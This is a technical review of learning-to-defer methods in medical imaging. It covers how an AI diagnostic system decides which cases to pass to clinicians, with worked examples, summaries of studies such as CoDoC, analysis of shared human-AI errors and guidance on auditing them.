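Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that combined accuracy is highest when each case goes to whichever of the model or the clinician is more likely to be right about it. This is true because only one of them decides each case, and that choice doesn't affect any other case.

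Both chances depend on the information the system has before it defers. If the clinician knows the patient's history but the system has only the image, h(x) is an average over all the histories that patients with such an image might have.

If clinicians have time for only some of the cases, the system should rank cases by the clinician's advantage, h(x) − m(x). It should then defer cases from the top of the list until clinicians run out of time or the advantage falls to zero.

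A confidence threshold ranks cases by m(x) alone. This ranking is correct if h(x) is the same for every case, which is the constant loss that Madras and colleagues described. It is also correct if clinicians' accuracy falls along with the AI's but more slowly, as in the earlier example with five levels of certainty. It is wrong when the AI is equally unsure about two cases but the clinician finds only one of them hard.

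### A thousand cases and 120 reads

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 images of three kinds:

| | Images | AI is right | Clinician is right | Clinician's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 96% | 93% | −3 points |
| Ambiguous | 120 | 60% | 62% | +2 points |
| From an unfamiliar scanner | 80 | 65% | 90% | +25 points |
| All images | 1,000 | 89.2% | 89.0% | −0.2 points |

The AI alone gets 892 right, and clinicians have time to read 120 images. If the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, a rule that defers the least confident cases sends clinicians all 120 ambiguous images, which adds only 2.4 correct answers. A rule that ranks cases by the clinician's advantage sends the 80 scanner images first, then 40 ambiguous ones. This adds 20 correct answers from the scanner images and 0.8 from the ambiguous ones.

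A planner who relied on the average-accuracy assumption would expect clinicians to be right on 89.0% of whatever they received:

| Rule | Images deferred | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident first | 120 ambiguous | 34.8 | 2.4 |
| Largest clinician advantage first | 80 scanner, 40 ambiguous | 30.8 | 20.8 |

The assumption exaggerates both gains and also makes the worse rule look better.

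The threshold's result also depends on small differences in the AI's confidence. If the AI were equally unsure about the ambiguous and the scanner images, a threshold could not separate them, and deferring 120 of these 200 images at random would add about 13 correct answers. If the AI were wrongly confident about the scanner images, a threshold would not defer them.

### Predicting the doctor's errors

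Both accuracies are known in the example, but a real system has to estimate them from past cases that include the image, the correct answer and a clinician's unaided read.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) did this with separate models for the AI's errors and the doctors' errors. The task was to decide from photographs of the back of the eye whether a patient with diabetes had retinal damage that needed a specialist. Many doctors graded each test image separately, and a group of doctors then agreed on a final grade, which served as the reference standard. The AI was more accurate overall, but doctors were less likely than the AI to err on about 5% of the images.

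The researchers trained two small extra networks to find such images. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other about an image, and the other whether the AI would disagree with the doctors. The system subtracted one prediction from the other and deferred the images on which the AI looked weakest compared with the doctors.

Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and the AI 4%. The best division of images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The researchers kept the total number of doctors' grades fixed, so each image left to doctors received more grades than before. Part of the gain came from these extra grades rather than from a good choice of images.

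Using the AI's uncertainty alone also beat both doctors and AI, though by less. Ranking the images by their true error rates, which a hospital wouldn't know in advance, did much better than ranking them by predicted ones. This suggests that predicting errors more accurately could improve results a lot.

One weakness is that the first network learned to predict disagreement between doctors, which isn't the same as error. If every doctor misreads an image in the same way, the network learns to rate such images as easy for doctors because they all agree. It could then send doctors some of the cases that they most consistently misread.

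### One network that diagnoses and defers

Mozannar and Sontag trained a single network to do both jobs. It has one output for each possible diagnosis and an extra one for "defer". The outputs add up to 1, and the largest one determines what happens to the case. For each training case, the loss is

loss = −log(output for the correct diagnosis) − R × log(output for "defer")

where R is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 if not. The negative logarithm of an output is close to zero when the output is near 1, and it grows as the output shrinks. If the clinician was wrong, the second term disappears and the network can reduce its loss only by favouring the correct diagnosis. If the clinician was right, training pushes up both outputs, which compete because the total is fixed.

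Over many similar cases, the average loss is lowest when each output is proportional to how often it would have been the right choice. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the likelier answer is right with probability *m*, the other answer with probability 1 − *m*, and the clinician with probability *h*. These add up to 1 + *h*, so the network divides each of them by 1 + *h*. "Defer" is then the largest output exactly when *h* is greater than *m*. If the AI accuracies in the example are the best a network can achieve on those images, the outputs are as follows:

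| | Likelier diagnosis | Other diagnosis | "Defer" | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.497 | 0.021 | 0.482 | AI |
| Ambiguous | 0.370 | 0.247 | 0.383 | Clinician |
| Unfamiliar scanner | 0.342 | 0.184 | 0.474 | Clinician |

A loss with this property is called consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the optimal rule given enough data and a flexible enough network. Training both parts together can also help a network with limited capacity, because that capacity can be used for cases that clinicians get wrong instead of those the network will defer anyway.

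The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays with a simulated expert. In one version, the expert was always right on films that showed medical support devices and right 70% of the time on the others. The method distinguished films with a finding from films without it better than separate models did. Its best score was 0.016 to 0.043 higher, depending on the finding, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the expert was 70% accurate on every film, modelling the expert separately was no better than using the AI's confidence alone, as the theory predicts.

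This expert never struggled with a faint shadow, so we can learn little from the X-ray test about cases that both the AI and clinicians find hard. The paper's test on small everyday photographs is more realistic because it used labels that about 50 people had given each photograph. People alone were 95.2% accurate, compared with 96.3% for the combination and 95.1% for a combination based on separate models.

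Later work found that the conditions about data and flexibility matter. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a problem that a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together solve without error. The 2020 loss and every other method they tried failed to find such a pair. They also proved, under a standard assumption in computer science, that no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find even a moderately good linear pair. They offered an exact method for moderately sized problems and a new loss for larger ones. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), some extensions of the 2020 loss to several experts have the same weakness.

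All these methods need a clinician's answer and a correct answer for each training case. As in the Michigan study, the clinician should have no part in setting the correct answer.

### CoDoC

A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial AI, because regulators approve a fixed version and the maker keeps its workings private. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presented CoDoC, a system for this situation. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, published a later version in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

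CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the true diagnosis and the clinician's decision in each past case, and does not use the image. At each score, it estimates how often the clinician is right and how often the AI is, separately for people with and without the disease. It then combines the estimates for the two groups, using a weight that reflects how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. The result is an "advantage function", and CoDoC defers cases in the score ranges where this function favours the clinician.

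Few past cases share exactly the same score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates by also counting cases with similar scores. Leibig and colleagues had instead searched directly for the thresholds that worked best on past mammograms. With plenty of data, the two approaches gave nearly identical results, but CoDoC did better on a small American dataset.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The long follow-up is a strength, because it also captures cancers that radiologists missed at screening, which the German study by Leibig and colleagues left out. A second test used an American screening centre that had supplied no training data for the AI, although CoDoC itself learned from local cases there. Each cell shows sensitivity and then specificity, in per cent:

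| Who reads the deferred exams | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC, set to find more cancers | CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One British radiologist | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 72.6 / 91.8 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| British double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| One American radiologist | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 | 50.0 / 91.2 |

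The most convincing result is for British double reading with fewer false alarms. CoDoC did better than either the radiologists or the AI on both measures, and human reads fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam.

Some of the other gains involve a trade-off. With one British radiologist and the setting that finds more cancers, CoDoC would find about 32 more cancers than the AI alone but also flag about 530 more healthy women. The researchers counted CoDoC's specificity as "non-inferior" because they allowed a margin of five percentage points, which is generous for screening. An AI alone can also find more cancers by flagging more women.

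CoDoC also improved a different AI on another American dataset. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% with about half the reads. That test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity figures are imprecise.

In the tuberculosis data, deferral helped three of the five AI systems but not the two strongest. These commercial systems and a group of three radiologists had read chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, with a sputum test as the reference standard. Half of these people formed the test set. CoDoC raised specificity for the three weaker systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points compared with using the AI alone.

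To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC train directly on the test data and defer up to ten separate score ranges. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the two strongest systems, so a better rule based on the score alone could have added almost nothing. A rule that used the image itself might still identify films that radiologists read better, because two films with the same score can be hard for different reasons. In the earlier example, CoDoC could not tell ambiguous images from scanner images if they received the same scores.

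CoDoC's estimates come from clinicians' recorded decisions, so they already reflect cases that are hard for both the AI and clinicians. If clinicians also do badly on cases with middling AI scores, the advantage function is smaller for those cases. But all the tests were simulations on past data, and Dvijotham and colleagues assumed that clinicians would read a deferred exam as they had read it originally.

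### Learning to defer with real radiologists

In the 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, ordinary learning to defer and the AI alone were each right 92.0% of the time on Collab-CXR, a collection of 324 chest X-rays with real radiologists' reads. Learning to defer did better on two larger collections, but only with simulated AI errors.

The variant that could also show the radiologist the AI's reading as guidance reached 97.5% accuracy on Collab-CXR while deferring 38.2% of cases. Radiologists who always saw the AI's output scored 92.3%, so the variant made about two-thirds fewer errors.

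The system decided separately for each of 14 possible findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, and a rule based only on the name of the finding also reached 97.5%. That rule assigns each finding to the AI, the radiologist or the radiologist with guidance, and the assignment is the same for every film. Its success is therefore no evidence that a deferral rule can identify the films that radiologists find hard.

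The size of the gain is also surprising, because each of the three options was right about 92% of the time on average. A rule that uses only the finding's name could reach 97.5% only if, for each finding, one option did far better than its own average. Adding the raw image data lowered the accuracy of the best kind of network to between 93.1% and 94.4%, which supports the researchers' suspicion that there were too few films to learn from.

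The radiologist in this study is also a composite. The researchers pooled the answers of up to ten radiologists into one because different films had different readers. Pooling hides which radiologists are good at what. It also removes many of the lapses that a single reader makes, and a hospital that defers a case to whoever is on duty relies on a single reader.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses the same collection but analyzes individual reads by 159 radiologists instead of pooling them. The reads cover two findings, with and without the AI's output. Each film has about seven answers per finding in each condition, which preserves some of the variation between readers, but the number of films is still 324.

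### Learned rules against uncertainty thresholds

A learned deferral rule depends on its training data, but a hospital's scanners and patients change over time. A plain measure of the AI's uncertainty might be less affected by these changes. In 2025, *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* tested this by comparing two learned rules with five ways of measuring uncertainty on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma.

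Good deferral should make the AI more accurate on the images it keeps. With both learned rules, this accuracy rose at first, but it started to fall at a deferral rate of about 15% for one rule and about 40% for the other. Small changes in the training penalty for deferral also caused large jumps in the deferral rate, so a hospital would find it hard to match the number of deferred images to its radiologists' hours.

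As expected, accuracy rose as the AI deferred more cases under three of the uncertainty measures, but it fell under a fourth, Monte Carlo dropout. Thresholds were also difficult to set because most uncertainty values were close to zero, so a small change in the threshold sometimes made the AI defer every case.

The researchers then blurred the images or added noise to imitate unfamiliar data. Blurring changed little, but with noise, one learned rule mostly deferred images that the AI would have read correctly. Only two uncertainty measures still worked as intended, and one of those produced values too small to set a practical threshold. In the most realistic test, which used photographs from an unfamiliar camera, none of the models diagnosed glaucoma well enough to allow a meaningful comparison of deferral rules.

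These results favour uncertainty thresholds, but they do not show which rule is best for a team. The study had no clinicians' reads, and the two learned rules were trained with a fixed penalty for deferral instead of a record of clinicians' correctness. They therefore learned to recognise the AI's errors but could not learn what clinicians are good at, which is their main potential benefit. For example, one learned rule mostly deferred images with glaucoma. This made the AI less accurate on the remaining images, but it could still help a team if specialists are much better than the AI at recognising glaucoma.

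An earlier study favoured learned rules more. In 2021, Liu and colleagues combined the two ideas by giving a learned rule the predictions of 50 networks and two measures of their uncertainty. In detecting fluid around the lungs on X-rays, this rule deferred 36% of patients, while a learned rule without this information had to defer 69% to reach the same performance. A threshold alone failed on another task, predicting from hospital records whether patients had other diseases. The 50 networks agreed on 86% of patients and were often wrong about them, so a threshold on their disagreement could defer at most 14%.

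In the 2025 study, this combined method was the one that mostly deferred images with glaucoma and did badly on noisy images. The earlier success may therefore have depended on test data that resembled the training data.

The unfamiliar scanner in the invented example shows why neither approach is enough alone. When the scanner arrives, there are no records of how clinicians or the AI perform on its images, so a learned rule's choices about them would be guesses. An uncertainty measure may flag the images as unusual, but it doesn't measure how well clinicians read them. If its clinicians already know such images, a hospital could reasonably defer all images from the new scanner at first and use the clinicians' reads to update the rule. If the hospital is allowed to retrain the AI, training it on these images would also reduce the need to defer.

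### When some errors are worse than others

The rule that maximizes accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If one is worse, the system should compare expected harm instead. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain kind of image have a disease, and missing it is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose also that clinicians reading these images detect the disease in 80% of the patients who have it and correctly clear 90% of those who don't.

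| Decision | Chance of being right | Expected harm per patient |
|---|---|---|
| AI records "no disease" | 90% | 0.1 × 20 = 2.00 |
| AI records "disease" | 10% | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |
| Clinician decides | 89% | 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.49 |

Letting the AI clear all these patients would maximise accuracy, because it would be right slightly more often than the clinician, but deferring them would minimise harm. These cases would be worth deferring even if the AI were perfectly calibrated and 90% confident.

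CoDoC's weight for sensitivity and specificity makes a similar adjustment. Raghu and colleagues considered a different inequality, in which an error by the AI counts for more than the same error by a doctor, for instance because patients find it harder to accept. The AI then has to be more accurate before it can handle a case without a doctor. This need not rule out automation. In their eye study, ranking by predicted errors picked out 44% of the images on which the AI made no errors, compared with 35% when ranking by uncertainty alone.

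### Limited reading time

There are two common ways to account for clinicians' time. The first is to cap the deferral rate, as Mozannar and colleagues did in 2023. The second is to apply a penalty, *c*, to each read and defer only if h(x) − m(x) is greater than *c*. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* applies the same penalty whether or not the radiologist sees the AI's output. In the invented example, with a penalty of five percentage points, the hospital would defer the 80 images from the scanner but none of the ambiguous ones. Clinicians would do 40 fewer reads, and the hospital would get 0.8 fewer correct answers.

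Counting reads is only approximate because some take longer than others. If a scanner image takes one minute and an ambiguous one takes three, deferring the first adds 0.25 correct answers per minute and deferring the second adds less than 0.01. When clinician time is the limit, the system should therefore rank cases by the clinician's advantage per minute. A case that takes a few seconds and offers a moderate advantage can then rank above a harder case with a larger advantage.

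Real cases also arrive one at a time, and a busy morning can create a queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies how an AI should defer when human capacity is limited, but it assumes that the human reviewers are always right. Its model can therefore show which cases are worth the wait only if clinicians don't find the deferred cases hard.

### Differences between clinicians

Whether to defer can depend on who is available. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being right about an ambiguous chest X-ray, a chest specialist 70% and a trainee 55%. The system should defer the X-ray to the specialist if one is on duty. If only the trainee is on duty, it would do better to use the AI's reading, or to hold the X-ray for the specialist if the patient can wait.

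A rule trained on one group of readers may work for others. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on British radiologists whose decisions it had not been trained on. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both compared with each radiologist alone, with average gains of 5.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. This suggests that the rule had learned something about what radiologists in general find hard, though it doesn't show that a single rule is best for each of them.

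Learning a separate rule for each clinician requires many recorded reads from each, especially for rare findings. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the case where each expert has supplied only a few. In practice, a system will probably have to pool some data across clinicians. It could start with the average for all clinicians and move towards an individual's record as that record grows.

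A clinician's accuracy can also vary over a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trains a deferral rule with a simulated expert, flipping more of the expert's answers as fatigue grows. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but before using it, a hospital would need to know how its own clinicians' accuracy changes during the day and whether tiredness affects hard cases more than easy ones.

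## What can be done with cases that neither the AI nor the clinician reads well?

A deferral rule only chooses whose answer to use. If the AI and the clinician would both misread a case, the result is wrong whichever of them decides it. The shared-error rate therefore caps what any rule can achieve:

combined accuracy ≤ 1 − shared-error rate

In the 2026 study of hoarse patients by Hou and colleagues, the clinician and the model were both wrong on 20.3% of reads, so no deferral rule could have got more than 79.7% right.

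Real deferral rules fall well short of the cap because it isn't known in advance which reader will be right. In the previous section's invented example, the AI is right on 60% of the ambiguous images and the clinician on 62%. If their errors on these images are independent, both are wrong on 15.2% (0.40 × 0.38), so the cap is 84.8%. But if nothing about the images shows which reader will be right, the best rule is to defer them all to the clinician, who gets 62% right.

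If the image is ambiguous, the case needs more information about the patient, because even a better reader would be looking at the same inconclusive image. If the finding is visible but unfamiliar to both the AI and the clinician, the case needs a reader with the relevant expertise.

### More information

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no deferral rule does better than the AI or the doctor alone. There are four equally likely diagnoses. The patient's vital signs narrow them to two, and so does the patient's account of the illness, but only one diagnosis fits both. The AI has only the vital signs and the doctor has only the account, so each guesses between two diagnoses and is right half the time. Any rule that picks one of their answers is also right half the time. A model that receives both the vital signs and the account is always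 right.

An alternative to deferral, called "learning to ask", uses two models. The first decides most cases alone. For the rest, a person supplies information, and the second model combines it with what the system already has. The cases most worth asking about are those where the second model's chance of being right, g(x), most exceeds the first model's, m(x). Deferral would instead rank cases by how much the person's chance of being right, h(x), exceeds m(x).

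One test of learning to ask used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each labelled by at least three physicians for four conditions. When the physicians' input was only "healthy" or "not healthy", learning to ask did no better than learning to defer. When the input was the share of physicians who saw each condition, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral. That gain came when physicians gave input on 90% of the X-rays, and the system beat both the physicians and the AI only when they gave input on at least 95%. Part of the gain may come from pooling several physicians' opinions, which a hospital would have to pay for.

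A patient's history is a cheaper source of information. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray can be pus, fluid or blood, but a persistent cough points to pneumonia, and without one cancer becomes more likely. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) measured how much a history helps. They asked 227 radiologists to judge X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, and randomly varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's history and whether they saw an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding, which the researchers compared with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

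Seeing the history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the reference standard by 4.0%. The gain is modest, and some of it may reflect closer agreement with the five specialists, who had also seen the history, rather than greater accuracy.

A further test can help much more if its errors have a different cause. Suppose a scan is right 90% of the time, regardless of what made the X-ray ambiguous. If clinicians read the ambiguous X-rays correctly 62% of the time, following the scan instead would add 28 correct diagnoses per 100 patients. The scan would add none on X-rays that clinicians read correctly 95% of the time, because they should keep their own reading whenever the scan disagrees. A deferral rule that finds ambiguous images is therefore useful for deciding whom to test, even if clinicians read those images no better than the AI does.

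A follow-up test should not fail for the same reason as the first. On a second chest X-ray from the front, the heart will hide the same area, but an X-ray from the side may show what lies behind it. Some tests are also too dangerous. Doctors avoid taking a tissue sample from a suspicious ovarian tumour because this can spread the cancer, as Christiansen and colleagues explain. Their remaining options are surgery or a later repeat ultrasound, though a cancer could grow during the wait.

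### A second reader

In their 2025 study of ovarian tumours, Christiansen and colleagues simulated several ways of bringing in another examiner:

| Arrangement | Examinations per patient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 1 | 82.6% |
| Current practice: a non-expert refers uncertain or suspicious tumours to an expert | 1.52 | 82.2% |
| AI and a non-expert, with an expert settling disagreements | 1.19 | 85.4% |
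| AI and an expert, with a second expert settling disagreements | 1.15 | 86.2% |
| AI alone | 1 | 86.3% |

Arbitration clearly beat current practice and needed far fewer referrals. But it did no better than the AI alone, and the published figures help explain why.

If the AI and the expert disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Adding their error rates (13.7% and 17.4%) therefore counts each disagreement once and each shared error twice. They disagreed on about 15% of patients, so they must both have been wrong on about 8%. If their errors were independent, they would both have been wrong on only 2.4%. The second expert never saw these shared errors, because the AI and the first expert agreed. Arbitrating disagreements therefore can't raise accuracy above about 92% here, the same cap that applies to deferral.

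The second expert also helped little with the disagreements. The same figures imply that this expert was right on about 61% of them, far below the experts' overall accuracy. Always siding with the AI would have given the right answer on about 62%.

Farzaneh and colleagues tried a similar design in Michigan. A second physician reviewed the 22.9% of films on which the first physician and the AI disagreed. This design scored 0.871, about the same as deferral, but took 1.23 physician reads per film instead of 0.21. By the same calculation, the first physician and the AI were both wrong on about 6% of films, twice as many as expected if their errors were independent.

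Arbitration avoids the cap if the arbitrator also reviews some cases on which the AI and the clinician agree. In a 2024 simulation by Konuk and colleagues, an expert made the decision when the AI and a non-expert disagreed or when the AI was too uncertain to answer. The expert could then correct an error that the non-expert and an uncertain AI would have shared. The results followed the same general pattern as deferral and varied less between AI models, but doctors had to spend more time.

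Adding readers and taking a majority vote helps when errors are lapses, but it lowers accuracy when the image misleads most readers. Suppose three readers vote and their errors on a given case are independent. The majority is right 64.8% of the time if each reader has a 60% chance of being right, but only 35.2% of the time if the image is misleading and each has a 40% chance.

Specialists help only if the problem is a lack of expertise and they have the expertise that is missing. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) compared intermediate physicians, senior physicians and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. The study counted a group as right if more than half of its answers were correct. The senior group was right on seven cases that the intermediate group got wrong, but the model was also right on all seven, so there was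 no case that only the senior physicians got right. All three got four cases wrong. For rare diseases, a hospital may need someone who treats that particular disease rather than a more senior physician.

### Combining the two opinions

Deferral discards the AI's opinion on the cases it passes on. An alternative is to average the physician's and the AI's ratings. In Michigan, a weighted average scored 0.871 and a plain average 0.860, compared with 0.869 for deferral, but averaging required physicians to read every film.

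Averaging the AI's and physician's ratings on only the deferred films would have changed very little. The AI deferred a film if its rating was within about one point of the middle of the eight-point scale, while physicians without serious doubts gave ratings at least 1.5 points from the middle. A plain average of the two therefore falls on the physician's side of the middle and gives the same answer as deferral. Averaging also cannot correct a shared error on a yes-or-no question, because if both ratings are on the wrong side of the middle, so is their average.

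When neither the AI nor the clinician reads a case well, combining the evidence behind their opinions can work better than relying on either opinion alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The clinician and the AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which is too low for treatment. If the two flags rest on independent evidence, together they raise it to 83.1%, so either reader alone would wrongly have left the patient untreated. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds almost no information, and the probability stays close to 6.5%.

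If there are many possible diagnoses, combining the AI's and the doctor's ranked lists can also produce the right one when both first choices are wrong. Suppose the AI ranks pneumonia first and the doctor ranks heart failure first, but both rank a blood clot in the lung second. If a first choice gets three points and a second choice gets two, the clot ranks first with four points.

Combining diagnoses from AI and physicians works only if a model or a physician lists the correct diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), language models left it off their lists in 34% to 54% of written cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases and missed it in the rest.

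A formula fitted to past cases can combine the AI's and the clinician's opinions while accounting for how much they overlap. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the best combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own probabilities scored 0.88. The researchers caution that radiologists might report different probabilities if they knew a formula would combine their estimates with the AI's.

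Without past cases, it is hard to guarantee that using the AI will improve decisions. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied decision-makers who don't know how accurate the AI is on their task. If human and AI errors are negatively correlated and the AI is at least somewhat informative, some way of using it is certain to help. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI must be more accurate, or the human less accurate, to guarantee an improvement.

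A comparison of human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini found that their errors were positively correlated, at 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of survey experiments, where 1 would be a perfect match. Prompts that told the models to think differently from people made the correlation negative in only one of 12 tests. This suggests that hospitals can't rely on prompts to make an AI's errors differ from their doctors', although the tasks were not medical.

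### Showing the AI's opinion to the clinician

A clinician who sees two flags from the same shadow and concludes that disease is 83% likely is treating related opinions as if they were independent. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and Agarwal and colleagues found signs of it in the radiologists they studied.

The AI in that experiment, a 2019 model called CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their probability estimates towards the AI's, but their performance did not improve on average. It improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worsened when the AI was uncertain. This is evidence against showing predictions on deferred cases, because a confidence threshold defers the cases on which the AI is uncertain.

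A weak hint from the AI can do harm when the clinician has already used the evidence behind it. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, a radiologist thinks this patient has a 50% chance of it, and the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, it looks like evidence for the finding, and if it were independent evidence, the radiologist should go up to 79%. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow that raised the AI's estimate. The AI may usually estimate 60% on films that look this suspicious to a radiologist, in which case 30% is a reason to go down.

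In the statistical model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, the AI's evidence had about a quarter of its full weight and counted as independent of their own. In the example, that would raise the estimate to about 59%, which is a smaller change but still in the wrong direction.

The gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out. On the quarter of reads where this theory predicted that AI would help, the average gap from the reference standard shrank by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other three-quarters, it grew by 0.033 to 0.043. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it was usually best to let either the AI or the radiologist decide alone. Even if a missed diagnosis was very harmful, radiologists should handle only about half the cases, and most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The radiologists had little time to get used to this AI, so more experience with it or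 better training could change the result.

Over-reliance can lower accuracy even without correlation neglect. On the deferred films in Michigan, the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the AI 59.6%. If physicians had seen the AI's answer and switched to it in a quarter of their disagreements, regardless of who was right, their accuracy would have fallen to about 67%, a quarter of the way to the AI's. Showing the answer helps only if physicians are good at telling when to switch.

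The theory gives some idea of when to show advice. Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the clinician already has. In their model, if overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps a clinician who ignores this overlap. Above one half, the AI helps only if its new evidence outweighs the double-counting. If overlap is above three-quarters and the clinician's evidence is exactly as informative as the background knowledge that both start with, the assisted clinician never beats both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

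Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, added a second factor: how much weight people give the AI. In their model, a more capable AI can make people who ignore the overlap *less* accurate if

overlap > 1 − trust / 2

where a trust of 1 means giving the AI's evidence full weight. With full trust, the danger starts at an overlap of 50%. The researchers estimated trust at 0.285 from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, which would put the threshold at about 86%. Distrust can therefore protect people from double-counting, although it also wastes good advice. In that experiment, AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone still did better than the people it was helping.

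A clinician and an AI who read the same X-ray probably share much of the same evidence. The same six researchers wrote both theoretical papers and suggest training AI to supply what people miss, which would reduce the overlap. For now, the safest approach is to hide the AI's prediction on deferred cases unless local records show that it helps. Sun and colleagues tested this approach in a version of learning to defer where the system also decides when to show the prediction.

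Showing clinicians the AI's opinion is more promising when they lack expertise that the AI has. In the study of rare orthopaedic diseases, only the model was right in 13 of the 40 cases. After the physicians saw its opinion, that number fell to four because one or both physician groups got the other cases right. The number of cases that the model and both physician groups all got wrong fell only from four to three.

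### Reporting an indeterminate result

Some cases will stay unclear. Farzaneh and colleagues suggest that an intensive-care dashboard could label a chest X-ray as consistent with ARDS, inconsistent with it or uncertain. The "uncertain" label avoids presenting a guess as a finding and can prompt a further test, though it doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

The label "indeterminate" is worth using if the next step is expected to do less harm than guessing. Judging by their follow-up decisions, the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues considered a missed finding about twice as bad as a false alarm. Suppose disease is 40% likely. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, reporting "no disease" has an expected harm of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and reporting "disease" has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If a scan can settle the question, and its cost and delay are a fifth as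 bad as a false alarm, reporting "indeterminate" has an expected harm of 0.2. With these numbers, "indeterminate" is the best report whenever the probability of disease is between 10% and 80%.

If no such scan exists, the treating doctor still has to decide whether to treat, and not treating the patient has the same effect as reporting "no disease". A probability would then be more useful than "indeterminate", because the doctor could weigh it against the risks of treatment.

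Clinicians' doubts only sometimes identify the cases that should be called indeterminate. The Michigan physicians had no serious doubts about most of the deferred films they misread. The ovarian ultrasound examiners judged themselves better, since their performance dropped sharply on tumours they called uncertain. But the AI's performance fell only modestly on those tumours, so many of them were not truly indeterminate.

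An indeterminate report is appropriate when the image itself is ambiguous and the next step is another test or a repeat examination. When the disease is unfamiliar to the clinician, an indeterminate report can harm the patient, who may wait months for a follow-up scan when a specialist could have recognised the disease on the first one. If a hospital can't tell which kind of case it has, it is usually sensible to ask a specialist first, provided the specialist can answer quickly and has experience with the suspected disease.

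## How can a hospital measure whether its clinicians and its AI fail on the same cases?

A hospital can have its clinicians and its AI read the same cases separately and then compare their mistakes. Amoei and colleagues call this a paired-error audit. They designed it for language models that act as a second reader, but it works for any AI that gives a diagnosis. To their knowledge, nobody has published an audit that compares unaided clinicians with a language model on a hospital's own cases.

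### The steps of a paired audit

Clinicians must read every case and record a diagnosis and a plan before they see any AI output, because the output could influence their answers. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI.

The hospital then runs the AI on the same cases, using the exact version it plans to install. An audit for deferral should probably give the clinician and the AI the information each will have in practice, although Amoei and colleagues would give both the same information. If the radiologist will know the patient's history and the AI will have only the film, that difference is one reason to defer, and an audit that removed it could understate h_def.

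Next, the hospital scores both sets of answers against a reference standard it chose in advance. Finally, it sorts the cases into four groups: both right, only the AI wrong, only the clinician wrong, and both wrong.

Scoring is likely to cost the most. Asking experts to settle only the cases on which the clinician and the AI disagree would save money, but on yes-or-no questions it would miss every shared error, because a clinician and an AI that are both wrong give the same answer. Disagreements are still worth checking. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error caused nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the staff doing the same job.

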